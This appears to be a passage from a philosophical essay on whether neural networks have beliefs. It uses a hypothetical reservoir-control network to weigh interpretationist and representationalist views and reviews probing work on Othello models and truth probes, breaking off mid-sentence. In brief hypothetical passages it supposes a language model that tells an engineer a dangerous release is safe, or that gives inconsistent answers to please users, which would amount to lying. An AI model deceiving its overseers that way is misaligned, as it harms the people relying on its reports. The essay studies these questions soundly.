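Dennett named the philosopher Jonathan Bennett as someone who thinks that our attributions of thoughts can always be highly determinate. Bennett (1993) replied in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* that this was not his view. He called Dennett's case for the possibility of widespread indeterminacy unanswerable, but said he had no idea how much of it there actually is. He also agreed that if no evidence settles which of two things an animal believes, we shouldn't suppose that one of them is right anyway. He rejected Quine's claim that the meanings in any language must be largely indeterminate, but thought one could do so while accepting that thoughts are often indeterminate.

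Bennett's real complaint was that Dennett made interpretation look like guesswork, when fairly definite rules can guide it. One of his examples is a monkey whose warning cry sends its companions up a tree. It might want them to believe that a leopard is nearby, or it might only want them to climb. Suppose that knowing a leopard is nearby can help monkeys in several ways, and that this monkey cries out whenever the knowledge could help its companions in any of those ways, even if climbing is not the right response. A desire to make them climb would then not explain all the cries. We can describe what the occasions have in common only by mentioning the leopard, and Bennett says this entitles us to include the leopard in the monkey's thoughts.

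Investigators could use this method to test whether the reservoir network tracks floods or only high water at the town bridge. They could simulate a blocked drain that floods the town while the river is low, or a burst dam upstream that has not yet raised the gauges. If the network moved the trucks in all such cases, and those cases shared no single sensor signal, the investigators would have reason to attribute beliefs about flooding to it. Bennett's method is more useful for finding out what a belief is about than how strong it is. Two investigators could agree that the network had beliefs about flooding and still disagree about whether it expected a flood.

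### The same choices from opposite beliefs

Brown and Jones made different bets, but in a footnote Dennett mentions two people who agree exactly on what a machine will do. They disagree about which program it is running, and so about which of its outputs are errors. He thinks the question of which program it is really running has no answer. People can disagree in the same way about an agent's beliefs and desires, because a choice depends on both how likely an outcome seems to the agent and how much it matters to them.

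Suppose a release from the reservoir floods the town if the flood plain is already wet, but soaks away harmlessly if it is dry. Two investigators give different accounts of the network's state of mind when it opened the gate. The values below measure how good or bad each outcome is from the network's point of view, compared with keeping the gate shut.

| | Reading A | Reading B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the ground is wet | 95% | 5% |
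| Value of a release on dry ground | +30 | +30/19 (about 1.58) |
| Value of a release on wet ground | −1 | −19 |
| Expected value of opening the gate | 0.05 × 30 − 0.95 × 1 = 0.55 | 0.95 × 30/19 − 0.05 × 19 = 0.55 |
| Expected value of keeping it shut | 0 | 0 |

On both readings, opening the gate was the better choice for the network. On Reading A, it was nearly certain that the town would flood but cared little about that. On Reading B, it considered a flood about twelve times as bad as a harmless release was good, but very unlikely. So if 95% confidence is enough for knowledge, the network knew on Reading A, but not on Reading B, that it was about to flood the town.

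The match is not a coincidence of these numbers. The expected value of an action $a$ is the sum, over every possible state of the world $s$, of the state's probability times the utility of taking that action in that state:

$$EU(a) = \sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s)$$

Only the products appear in the sum. If $p_A(s)\,u_A(a,s) = p_B(s)\,u_B(a,s)$ for every action in every state, the two readings give every action the same expected value, and so predict the same choices. It is easy to construct such readings. Start with Reading A, choose any other probabilities you like, as long as none of them is zero, and set

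$$u_B(a,s) = u_A(a,s)\,\frac{p_A(s)}{p_B(s)}$$

For a network that is 50% confident the ground is wet, this gives values of +3 for a dry release and −1.9 for a wet one, so opening the gate is again worth 0.55.

Giving the network more information doesn't help us tell the readings apart either, provided its sensors are equally reliable on both. Suppose a soil sensor sends a signal that is nine times as likely on dry ground as on wet. The network's confidence that the ground is wet falls from 95% to about 68% on Reading A, and from 5% to about 0.6% on Reading B. It opens the gate on both. If the signal is instead nine times as likely on wet ground, its confidence rises to about 99.4% on Reading A and 32% on Reading B, and it keeps the gate shut on both. On either reading, the network opens the gate unless the new evidence is more than 30/19 (about 1.58) times as likely on wet ground as on dry.

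Davidson's comparison with temperature fits these readings better than it fits Brown and Jones, since a formula converts one reading into the other without changing any prediction. But the question "Is it above 20 degrees outside?" is incomplete until someone names a scale. When water is just freezing, the answer is yes in Fahrenheit and no in Celsius. If the network's choices were all we had to go on, asking whether it was confident of a flood would be incomplete in the same way.

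### Goals, errors and simplicity

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that we can't decide between rival readings by choosing the simplest. They were studying inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program tries to infer what people want from what they do. Because people make systematic mistakes, the program has to infer their goals and their mistakes together.

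Armstrong and Mindermann represent a person's goals as a reward function $R$, which gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1. A planner $f$ turns those goals into behaviour $\pi$, so that $f(R) = \pi$. The planner includes all of the person's rationality and all of their biases and other failings. They assume an observer who already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation wouldn't help. The observer still can't rule out any goals, because for any reward function there is some planner that turns it into the person's behaviour. For example, one planner produces that behaviour whatever the goals are.

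Many of these explanations look absurd, and a preference for simplicity would seem to be a natural way to exclude them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation. They then consider the planner $-f$, which treats every reward function as if it were its opposite. If you reverse the goals as well, the two changes cancel out:

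$$(-f)(-R) = f(R) = \pi$$

Reversing both the network's goal and the way it picks actions takes very little extra code, so the new explanation is about as simple as the old one. Suppose we explain a network's behavior by saying that it wants to keep a town safe and competently protects it. An almost equally simple explanation is that it wants the town destroyed and always picks the action that serves this goal worst. Some explanations that are even less helpful are among the simplest, such as that the network has no goals and just behaves as it does, or that its only goal is to do exactly what it does, which it achieves perfectly.

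These results assume that the program is written in a "reasonable" language, since someone could design a language in which their favourite explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanations people find sensible are more complex than the absurd ones, because a full account of someone's biases needs a lot of detail. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their result about reversed goals doesn't depend on this conjecture, and it is enough to show that we can't use simplicity to tell whether someone wants something or its opposite. Simplicity doesn't help with the reservoir either, because stating each reading takes one probability and two values.

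People nevertheless often agree about what others want and when they are making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and didn't learn them by observing behaviour. The two researchers call these normative assumptions, and think a few simple ones might be enough.

### What could break the tie

An admissible interpretation meets every constraint that a good interpretation must meet, so the more constraints there are, the fewer interpretations are admissible. In his early work, Lewis was confident that there are enough constraints to prevent two radically different interpretations of the same person from both being admissible. If two such interpretations of Karl met every constraint on his list, he would have concluded that the list was incomplete.

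Economists have long used the assumption that a prize is worth the same to someone whatever state the world turns out to be in, which would distinguish the two readings. *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation* (Elliott 2021) discusses theorems by Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage. Many people take these theorems to show that if someone's choices are consistent in certain ways, only one set of beliefs and desires fits them. This seems to conflict with the reservoir example, where two sets fit equally well, but Savage's approach avoids the conflict by assuming that a prize's worth doesn't depend on the state of the world.

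Offering the network a bet shows what this assumption does. The network can choose to get some extra fuel if the ground turns out to be wet, or the same amount if it turns out to be dry. Reading A predicts that it will bet on wet, while Reading B predicts that it will bet on dry if the fuel is worth the same to it either way. If the network bets on wet, Reading A seems to be right. But a defender of Reading B could reply that the network cares much more about fuel when the ground is wet. If it cares 361 times as much (19 × 19), Reading B once again matches Reading A on every bet.

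The value of a prize often depends on what happens, though a factor of 361 sounds far-fetched. Baccelli's *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (2017) describes an expert on a country's politics who expects a certain candidate to win an election and thinks it would be a disaster. She would care so little about money after his victory that she has no reason to bet on it. Someone who tried to learn her opinion from her bets would get it wrong. Baccelli argues that she is not irrational, and that the measuring technique requires Savage's assumption but rationality does not. Fuel could easily be worth more to the network during a flood, when there are pumps to run, and nobody has a good way to say how much more it should be worth to a machine.

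Counterfactual tests can sometimes reveal that the value of a prize varies with which event occurs. Baccelli's main example is Mr Smith, a surgeon whose wife is about to have an operation that will either cure her or kill her. He thinks the two outcomes are equally likely. If she dies, he will become cautious about money, valuing any sum at only its square root. He can bet either on her death or on an event that has a 10% chance and can happen only if she lives. With a prize of 100, he prefers to bet on the 10% event, because that bet is worth 10 to him and the bet on her death is worth 5. With a prize of 9, he prefers to bet on her death, because that bet is worth 1.5 and the other is worth 0.9. An observer who varied the prize would see Smith switch bets and would realise that his bets don't directly reveal his beliefs.

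Varying the stakes would not expose Reading B. Compared with Reading A, it multiplies every value on wet ground by 19 and divides every value on dry ground by 19, so the same options come out ahead at any stakes. A better test is to let the network influence the ground. Suppose that it can run drains before opening the gate, and that on both readings this multiplies the odds of dry ground by nine. The drains use fuel worth 7 units on Reading A. To keep matching Reading A on bets involving fuel, Reading B has to value the same fuel at 133 units if the ground is wet and about 0.37 if it is dry. The expected values are then:

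| | Reading A | Reading B |
|---|---|---|
| Open the gate without draining | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Run the drains, then open the gate | 1.96 | 0.32 |

Reading A predicts that the network will run the drains, but Reading B does not. A defender of Reading B could make the predictions match again by adding that every outcome matters about six times as much to the network once the drains have run. But this is a much odder claim than that fuel matters more in a flood, and other ways of influencing the ground would generally need a different multiplier.

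*A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* gets a similar, general result by modeling people who make observations and then choose both an action and a bet. Their choices reveal which bets are worth the same to them whatever happens, and an observer can use those bets to work out their probabilities. Baccelli originally claimed that any complete solution to the problem of working out people's probabilities from their choices would need information about their preferences beyond those choices. Baccelli later argued that the problem may be solvable even when the person has no influence over what happens.

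Other philosophers think choices can't settle this much about beliefs and desires. Elliott concludes that choices leave both radically underdetermined, and that the theorems give no good reason to think otherwise. Hattiangadi and Stefansson argue that an interpretationist who relies on the existing theorems has three options, and that none of them lets us work out someone's beliefs and desires from facts that don't already mention them. The drain test is consistent with these conclusions, because it assumes that the network maximises expected value and doesn't care about draining for its own sake. But it does show that readings that make the same predictions about one set of choices may make different predictions about a larger set.

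Another constraint is that beliefs must fit the evidence. In the soil sensor example, correct updating doesn't decide between the readings, because the network updates its confidence correctly on both. Lewis's principle of charity is stricter, since it requires us to attribute the beliefs that someone ought to have. If it had rained for a week and the network had received the rainfall figures, it ought to have expected wet ground, which favours Reading A. But the network may have ignored the figures. In that case Reading B could be true, and an investigator who relied on charity would wrongly attribute knowledge to a careless network.

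Lewis later added a preference for natural contents. The standard example is the made-up word "grue", which applies to green things up to a certain date and to blue things afterwards. Before that date, everything people say about green things fits the hypothesis that "green" means grue. Lewis held that green is the better interpretation because green things are really alike in a way that grue things are not. According to Elliott, Lewis thought he needed some restriction like this because even a perfectly rational person's evidence and choices fit far too many sets of beliefs and desires.

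This constraint counts against some of Armstrong and Mindermann's explanations, such as the one that gives a network the goal of doing exactly what it does, which is about as unnatural as a goal can be. The explanation on which a network wants a town destroyed but always acts against that goal fails because Lewis expects agents to choose roughly what they think will serve their goals. But Readings A and B both pass, since they are about the same things, wet ground and a flooded town, and differ only in the probability and importance they assign to them. According to Elliott, the usual view is that when several interpretations tie for best, it is indeterminate which of them is true.

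That leaves facts about the inside of the network, which Davidson would set aside and Lewis would allow. On Lewis's later view, as Elliott describes it, a physical state counts as a particular belief if it typically plays that belief's role, even if it behaves unusually in one individual. So if a pattern of activations goes with strong confidence in most networks, it might count as strong confidence in the reservoir network too. But it is not obvious whether to compare the network with copies of itself, with others of the same design, or with all networks, and each comparison could give a different answer.

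If investigators examined the inside of the network, they might find one quantity that changed with the evidence about the ground and a separate one that reflected how bad a flood would be. If the first quantity was at 95% when the gate opened, this would strongly favour Reading A. But to decide whether to open the gate, the network only has to compare the strength of the new evidence with a cut-off of about 1.58. Training that rewards good decisions could produce this comparison without producing a separate number for how likely a flood is. In that case, the investigators could know everything about how the network made its decision and still have no reason to favour either reading.

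## Belief as an internal state of the system

Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have an internal state that represents it and plays the role of a belief. On this view, if two interpretations of a network predict the same choices but only one matches the network's internal states, that one is better. But representationalists still have to explain what the role of a belief is and where a state's content comes from.

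### Stored where it can guide action

Jerry Fodor gave the best-known version of the view in *The Language of Thought* (1975) and *Psychosemantics* (1987). He thought the brain contains symbols that combine much as words do in a sentence. To believe that the ground is wet is to have a combination of symbols with that meaning, stored where it guides inference and action. Philosophers often call this place the "belief box". Someone who wants the ground to be wet has the same combination in the "desire box". The boxes are a metaphor for how the system uses the symbols, which could be scattered across the brain.

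Fodor holds that thinking is a process in which some of these symbols cause others. If the reservoir network worked this way, "the ground is wet" and "a release on wet ground floods the town" would together produce "this release will flood the town". That one state could then affect whether the network opened the gate, where it sent the trucks and what it told the engineer.

Nobody stores everything they believe. Dennett pointed out that people believe zebras in the wild don't wear overcoats, though few have ever thought about it. Representationalists usually reply that this belief is implicit, because people can easily infer it from things they have stored. Since some inferences are easier than others, some cases of knowledge are a matter of degree. A network that had stored both premises about wet ground but never combined them would be one easy inference away from believing that the town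 would flood. Stich's engineer Oscar was much further away, because his inference needed a theorem that nobody had proved yet.

### Why beliefs would have to be separate states

One argument for representationalism has three premises:

1. Beliefs cause actions.
2. Someone can have two beliefs that would each lead to the same action, yet act on only one of them.
3. One belief can act while another lies idle only if the two are separate internal states.

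William Ramsey, Stich and Joseph Garon illustrate this in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990). Alice wants to check her email and believes she can do it at her office. She also wants to talk to her research assistant and believes he is there. Either belief would be enough for her to go to the office, but we ordinarily think she might go only because of the email.

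An interpretationist can accept that people sometimes have beliefs they don't act on, and deny that this requires each belief to be a separate state. She might say that Alice went to check her email if she would have stayed at home had the email been down. Interpretationists are happy to use such facts about what Alice would do. But suppose that Alice would then have gone to see her assistant instead. This test can no longer establish why she went, because she would have gone either way. Representationalists can say that only one of the beliefs took part in the process that led her to go. An interpretationist who considers only behaviour may have to say that there is no fact about which belief she acted on.

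Idle beliefs matter because a ban on knowingly causing catastrophe covers anything the system knows, whether or not that knowledge influenced its decision. The reservoir network might have had a belief about the flood that guided its orders to the crew but played no part in its decision about the gate. Representationalists can easily describe such a case, though they would not count a state that never guided anything as a belief.

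### A machine that looks up its answers

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that can hold an hour's typed conversation on any subject. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation of that length in which the machine's replies make sense. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that starts with it and types the next line. After each later remark, it finds one that starts with the whole exchange so far and again types the next line. Block concluded that the only intelligence involved was the programmers'.

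Representationalists can explain why the machine believes nothing. If you ask it whether a release will flood the town, and later whether to move the trucks, it takes its answers from different entries. No single state carries the claim about the flood and guides both answers. The programmers could change one entry without changing the other.

Block's machine is a difficult case for interpretationists who look only at behaviour. It seems to pass Dennett's compression test for having beliefs, since a short description of what it believes would predict a huge number of its replies. Lewis can deny that it has beliefs, because he also counts facts about a system's inside. Dennett usually replies to such cases that no such machine could exist. Suppose a person makes ten remarks and chooses each from only 1,000 possibilities. A table with one reply for every possible history would need about $10^{30}$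 entries, far more than a network with a trillion ($10^{12}$) weights could store. Any real system that converses well must therefore do more than look up its answers. This is a good reason to expect structure inside actual networks, but it doesn't settle whether Block's machine would have beliefs if someone did build it.

A network could also behave like a lookup table over a narrow range, as the reservoir network would if its answer to the engineer were only a stock reassurance.

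### The queen that comes out early

An example from Dennett counts against this view. In *A Cure for the Common Code?* (1978), his review of Fodor's *The Language of Thought*, he recalls a chess programmer's complaint that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description helps opponents predict the program's play, since they can expect to spend the game chasing its queen. But the program contains no such instruction, and the tendency results from many rules about other things.

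Dennett concludes that we can correctly attribute a belief to a system that has no matching state. Fodor replies in *Psychosemantics* that a thought needs a state of its own only when it is a step in a mental process. If the chess program works out that its queen could take a bishop, and moves the queen for that reason, it must represent that possibility. Saying that it tends to move its queen early only describes how it gets from one such step to the next. On Fodor's view, the program doesn't literally believe that it should get its queen out early.

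Suppose the reservoir network regularly opened the gate too soon because of how its rules combined. An engineer might usefully say that it thinks early releases are safe. Dennett could accept this as a real belief, and the network would then have an excuse, since it can't have known that a release was dangerous if it believed the release was safe. Fodor would look for a state that represented today's release as safe or dangerous. If such a judgement guided the network at all, it was probably the kind of step that Fodor thinks needs its own state.

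### Networks without separate beliefs

Ramsey, Stich and Garon agreed that ordinary talk about beliefs assumes separate states, but argued that neural networks might not have such states. They trained a small network, with 16 input units, four units in the middle and one output unit, to judge whether 16 claims were true, including "dogs have fur". They then trained another network on the same claims plus one more, "fish have eggs". The weights of the two networks differed throughout, and no part of the difference was the belief that fish have eggs. Since a network uses many of the same weights to judge every claim, they thought it made no sense to ask which stored claims had produced a particular answer. They concluded that if human memory works like this, people don't have beliefs either.

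One reply is that Ramsey, Stich and Garon should have looked for beliefs in the network's activations, since each claim produces its own pattern in the middle units even though all the claims share the same weights. They anticipated this and objected that activations last only a moment, while people keep their beliefs for years. The objection is fair for standing beliefs, but it matters less for the reservoir, because the judgement about today's release would itself be a passing state. Andy Clark added that researchers who group a network's activation patterns by similarity can find an orderly structure that they could not see in a list of weights.

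Another reply is that beliefs don't have to be separate in the way the argument requires. Chalmers thinks that a network can have propositional attitudes even if it isn't designed around them, and Dennett never expected each belief to match its own part of the machinery.

There is also some evidence that large networks store facts more separately than the four middle units could. Chalmers describes an experiment in which researchers edited one layer of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it didn't name the Eiffel Tower when given the words "Rome has a tower called". The researchers had therefore changed something narrower than a person's belief about where the tower is.

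### Information and use

If investigators find a separate state in the reservoir network, they still need to know what it represents. Chalmers surveys theories of mental content and finds that many of them rely on information, use or both. According to information principles, a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions. For example, some neurons represent edges at a certain angle because they fire when such an edge is in view. According to use principles, what a state represents depends on its effects. If strengthening a pattern of activations makes a system talk about cats or go looking for them, this is evidence that the pattern represents cats.

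Fred Dretske defined information strictly. A state $s$ carries the information that $p$ if, given certain background conditions,

$$P(p \mid s) = 1$$

As Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, a state can't carry false information on this definition, so Dretske needed another way to allow for mistakes. He proposed that a state represents whatever it carried information about while the system was learning. Suppose that during training, a pattern appeared in the reservoir network only when the town was about to flood. If a broken gauge later triggers that pattern on a dry day, the pattern still represents a flood, and the network may have a false belief. Other philosophers require only that a state make $p$ more likely in order to carry the information that $p$.

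A pattern in the network can carry information about a future flood even though the flood can't have caused it. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a barometer, which carries information about a coming storm although neither causes the other, because a drop in air pressure causes both the reading and the storm. Rising water could similarly cause both the pattern and the flood.

Chalmers says that information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Use works better for these, though it often leaves several possible contents open. Use also has a serious weakness here, because a belief's effects depend on what the system wants. Investigators who relied only on use could therefore end up choosing between Readings A and B again. Information gives them another method, which is to look for a state that follows the evidence about the ground whatever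 the stakes.

### Four requirements for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose a more practical test for language models. Bets, a common way to measure a person's beliefs, work badly on a language model because it can't receive the winnings and may not care about money. But researchers can read and change every number inside the model, so Herrmann and Levinstein suggest looking there for a tag that marks claims as true or false, or as more or less likely, and that the model uses to work out what to write. They set out four requirements, each of which a tag can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

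Accuracy requires the tag to be mostly right about matters where we expect the model to have true beliefs. Suppose investigators take a pattern to mean "the town will flood". If the pattern appears on half the days when the town floods and half the days when it stays dry, it fails this requirement. A single false alarm wouldn't disqualify it, since beliefs can be false.

A tag must also be coherent across related claims. Suppose it gives "the town will flood" a probability of 0.9 and "the town will not flood" 0.8. These add up to 1.7 rather than 1, so they can't both be the model's degree of confidence. People are sometimes incoherent too, but if a tag often gave such answers, we couldn't use it to tell what the model expected.

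Uniformity requires the same tag to work across different subjects. A tag that accompanies true claims about river levels but false claims about roads and schools would be useful for predicting the river, but it wouldn't be a general mark of truth. This matters because the network has to combine facts about water, streets and timetables to conclude that a release will flood a school.

The remaining requirement is use, meaning that the state must affect the network's output. Goldstein and Levinstein show how a state could fail this requirement with the example of a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello from a list of earlier moves. A probe might read the list of moves off the network's activations and compute from it which squares are black or white. It could then describe the board perfectly even if the network had no representation of the board. To rule this out, researchers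 can change the state that the probe reads and check whether the network's predicted moves change as they should.

Mendozza and Søgaard tested large models against all four requirements in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) and found strong results for accuracy but only moderate ones for coherence.

Herrmann and Levinstein want a belief-like state to be useful to researchers as well as to the model, so a state that played a belief's role but was too hard to interpret wouldn't meet their standard. That standard is reasonable for measuring beliefs, but it suits a ban on knowingly causing catastrophe less well, since a network shouldn't count as ignorant of a flood just because its designers made it hard to interpret.

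### Representations without stable plans

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet philosophers' main conditions for representation. Probes show that the models' activations carry information about the world, and interventions show that these activations affect what the models write. Fodor also required representations to interact in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning, and Goldstein and Levinstein think there is growing evidence that those in language models do.

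Some philosophers require a system's representations to have the same structure as what they represent, as distances on a map match distances on the ground. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a test by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick of GPT-3, a model trained only on text. Patel and Pavlick gave the model grids of zeros with a single 1, along with a few examples that stated the direction of the 1. Even when the examples covered only north and east, the model could correctly describe directions to the south and west. It could also handle a rotation of the whole scheme, which suggests that it had learned how the directions relate to each other.

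Others think a state's content depends on what it was selected for. Toads have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving things, and evolution kept these states because they helped toads catch flies. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training selects in the same way, by keeping weights that reduce a network's errors. They don't think it matters that mutations are random while changes in training are not.

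Goldstein and Levinstein are much less sure that language models have beliefs and desires, because these also require stable dispositions to act. Slightly rewording a question can make a model behave very differently. If a representation guides behaviour under one wording but not another, it is hard to say that it functions as a belief. Software agents built on language models now carry out long programming tasks and revise their plans when something fails, which seems to involve beliefs and desires. But Goldstein and Levinstein point out that users set these agents' goals, that the agents they consider start each session without memories, and that the agents' behaviour seems to come from a mix of competing influences.

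One response they suggest is that each session is a separate agent with its own beliefs. In the reservoir case, if the engineer asked her question in a new session that had no access to the gauges, the agent that told her the release was safe may have known nothing about the water, even though the agent at the gate knew a great deal. Investigators would then have to work out which agent's knowledge the ban covers. The other response is that a model may have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things in different sessions to achieve it, which would make its inconsistent answers evidence of lying. The question seems easier for representationalists to settle than for interpretationists, because researchers can study a model's internal states in far more detail than a person's.

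### The argument from missing intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models can't have these intentions. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else recognizes the cricket bat and assumes she is referring to it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to agree that she has said something false, which suggests that her intention helps determine what her words mean. The intention needn't be conscious. It can consist in her thought about the animal explaining why she spoke.

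They give several reasons to think language models have nothing like this. Software first splits a text into tokens, which are chunks of characters that often don't match units of meaning, and gives each one a number. The number for "bat" is the same whether the text is about animals or cricket. The same kind of network can learn from protein structures or brain scans, and they see no way for the network to represent that its numbers stand for words. Since training rewards the network for predicting tokens, they think any beliefs it had would be about which tokens tend to occur together.

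The point about "bat" is true only of the network's starting numbers. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, each layer then updates the numbers for a word using the words before it, so those for "bat" can differ between a text about caves and one about cricket. The argument from training is also weaker than it looks. Herrmann and Levinstein reply to similar arguments that what a system is trained to achieve doesn't determine how it achieves it. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but they came to track the truth about many things because this helped. The neurons that detect edges also have no label marking them as being about edges, and they don't need one on an information theory of content.

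Whether a system's words have meaning is also a different question from whether it has beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine someone who speaks no French but reads French sentences aloud. She has beliefs whether or not she means anything by those sentences. Conversely, Grindrod's *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) argues that words can have meaning without the right mental states behind them, because a model's words can get their meaning from the language that people already speak.

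Hattiangadi and Schoubye also deny that language models have beliefs about the things their words seem to name. If they are right, a language model that told the engineer the release was safe wasn't lying. The engineer gave its words a meaning, as she might if an ant left a trail in the sand that looked like a sentence. A ban on knowingly causing catastrophe would then never rule out anything the model did, however much damage it caused. But the reservoir network gets readings from gauges that rise and fall with the river, so an argument about systems that learn only from words doesn't show that it has no beliefs about the flood.

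## Evidence for belief-like states inside neural networks

Researchers can examine a particular network to check whether it has states that work like beliefs. Since 2022, they have done so with networks that learn board games and with large language models. They mostly use probes and deliberate changes to a network's activations, called interventions.

### How to build and test a probe

Suppose investigators want a flood probe for the reservoir network. They simulate 10,000 afternoons and label each one by whether the town floods. They run the network on every afternoon and save its activations at one layer, which is one stage of its computation. Then they train a classifier on 8,000 of these records, adjusting it until its answers match the labels, and test it on the other 2,000. The classifier receives only the activations, not the gauge readings. If it correctly predicts which of the new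 afternoons end in a flood, the activations must contain information about flooding.

The simplest classifier is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and turns the total into a probability:

$$p(\text{flood}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the further the activations lie in that direction, the higher the probability the probe assigns to a flood.

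A nonlinear probe is a small network. It can pick up information stored in more complicated ways, but it may also compute part of the answer itself, like a probe that works out an Othello board from a list of moves. One check is to train the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights and see how much worse that probe does.

A probe that passes this check still shows only a correlation. A mechanic can tell from an engine's noise how fast the engine is turning, but the noise doesn't drive the wheels. The network might produce the pattern as a by-product and never use it. Investigators can test this by changing the pattern to what it would be before a flood, leaving the other activations alone, and letting the network finish its computation. If the network now sends the trucks uphill on a dry day, the pattern helps cause its orders. A probe can help test three of the four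 requirements for a belief-like state (accuracy, coherence and uniformity), but testing the fourth, use, requires an intervention like this one.

### A network that tracks an Othello board

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the mover's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on discs all over the board.

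In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict a legal next move in Othello, using 20 million games written as lists of moves. They gave it no rules and never showed it a board. On new games, its first choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. It can't have done this by memorising games, because another copy, trained on data that left out every game that began with one particular opening move, out of four possible, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

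Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares, not much better than the roughly 27% they misclassified on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes misclassified only 1.7% at the best layer, compared with 26.2% at the same layer of the untrained network.

To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues picked a square and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output changed to a different colour. They had to repeat the edit in several layers, because later layers would otherwise have partly undone it using unedited information. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting an error for each legal move missed and each illegal move included. Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors after the edit,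 whereas its original predictions would have averaged 2.68. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No game in the network's training data led to any of these boards, so it couldn't have been repeating moves from similar positions.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the linear probes had failed because of how the discs were labelled. The network records whether a disc belongs to the current player or the opponent, rather than its colour. A disc is black if it belongs to the current player on Black's turn or to the opponent on White's turn, and a linear probe can't compute this either-or combination from the disc's owner and whose turn it is. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes were right about up to 99.6% of squares,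 compared with 75% for colours.

Editing the board also became much simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding a multiple of a single direction $v$ to the activations at each layer:

$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

This left an average of 0.10 errors, about as few as the earlier method. Erasing a disc in the same way left 0.02.

The Othello experiments are strong evidence for accuracy and use. A representationalist can point to a state for each square that carries information about that square and affects the predicted moves in the right way. She might still hesitate to call it a belief, because it guides only a list of legal moves. An interpretationist could have attributed knowledge of the board without examining the network's internals, because assuming it knows the board predicts its moves almost perfectly. To her, the edited network behaves as if it were mistaken about a disc.

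The correction about colours is also an example of a probe doing part of the computation itself, since the nonlinear probes could read black and white from a network that represented the colours in other terms.

### One model of the board or many local rules

The network could find legal moves with one general method or with many local rules. One such rule might be that E4 is legal if E4 is empty, D4 is the opponent's and C4 is the current player's. A 2024 post on the forum LessWrong takes the second view in its title, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) cites the post in its own study of the network.

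Nanda and colleagues had already found a sign that the network takes shortcuts. If it always worked out the board before the legal moves, the complete board should be readable at an earlier layer than the correct list of moves. But from about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes readable at an earlier layer than the board, and this happened more often as the game went on. Late in the game few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so the network can often find them with a rough rule, without the whole board. Still, editing the network's internal representation of the board in endgames changed its predictions as expected, with an average of 0.112 errors. The network therefore seems to use the board as well as the shortcuts.

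More recent work mostly still describes the network as having a model of the board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the results from Li and colleagues striking evidence for one, and *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats the network as having learned the rules too. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looks for individual neurons that follow rules, but it also describes the network as updating its model of the board and then using that model to predict legal moves. This suggests the two views are compatible, since many local rules could write to a shared record of the board and others could read from it.

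A shared record would be enough for Fodor, who requires a state for each step in the network's reasoning but not for the rules that lead from one step to the next. The rules matter more for uniformity, because a collection of separate rules could be right about nearly every position and wrong about a few that none of them covers. If the reservoir network had learned a separate rule for each familiar kind of storm, its excellent forecasts in those storms would be poor evidence that it foresaw a flood in an unfamiliar one. An interpretationist would reach the same conclusion for a different reason, which is that attributing a forecast to the network would stop predicting its behaviour in storms the rules didn't cover.

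### The search for a mark of truth

Language models deal with claims on every subject, so researchers have looked for a general pattern in their activations that separates what a model takes to be true from what it takes to be false. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained early probes for such a pattern on 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. These included the true statement "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and the false statement that hyenas live in fresh water. They trained the probes on five subjects and tested them on the sixth, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by learning facts about the subjects it was trained on.

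Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta, and added a set of statements about capital cities. They read the activations at the end of each sentence because the model processes text from left to right and has information about the whole sentence only at that point. The probes correctly classified 69% to 97% of statements, depending on the subject and the layer.

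They then tested the probes on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". These are the accuracies at the fourth-last layer, where guessing would score about 50%:

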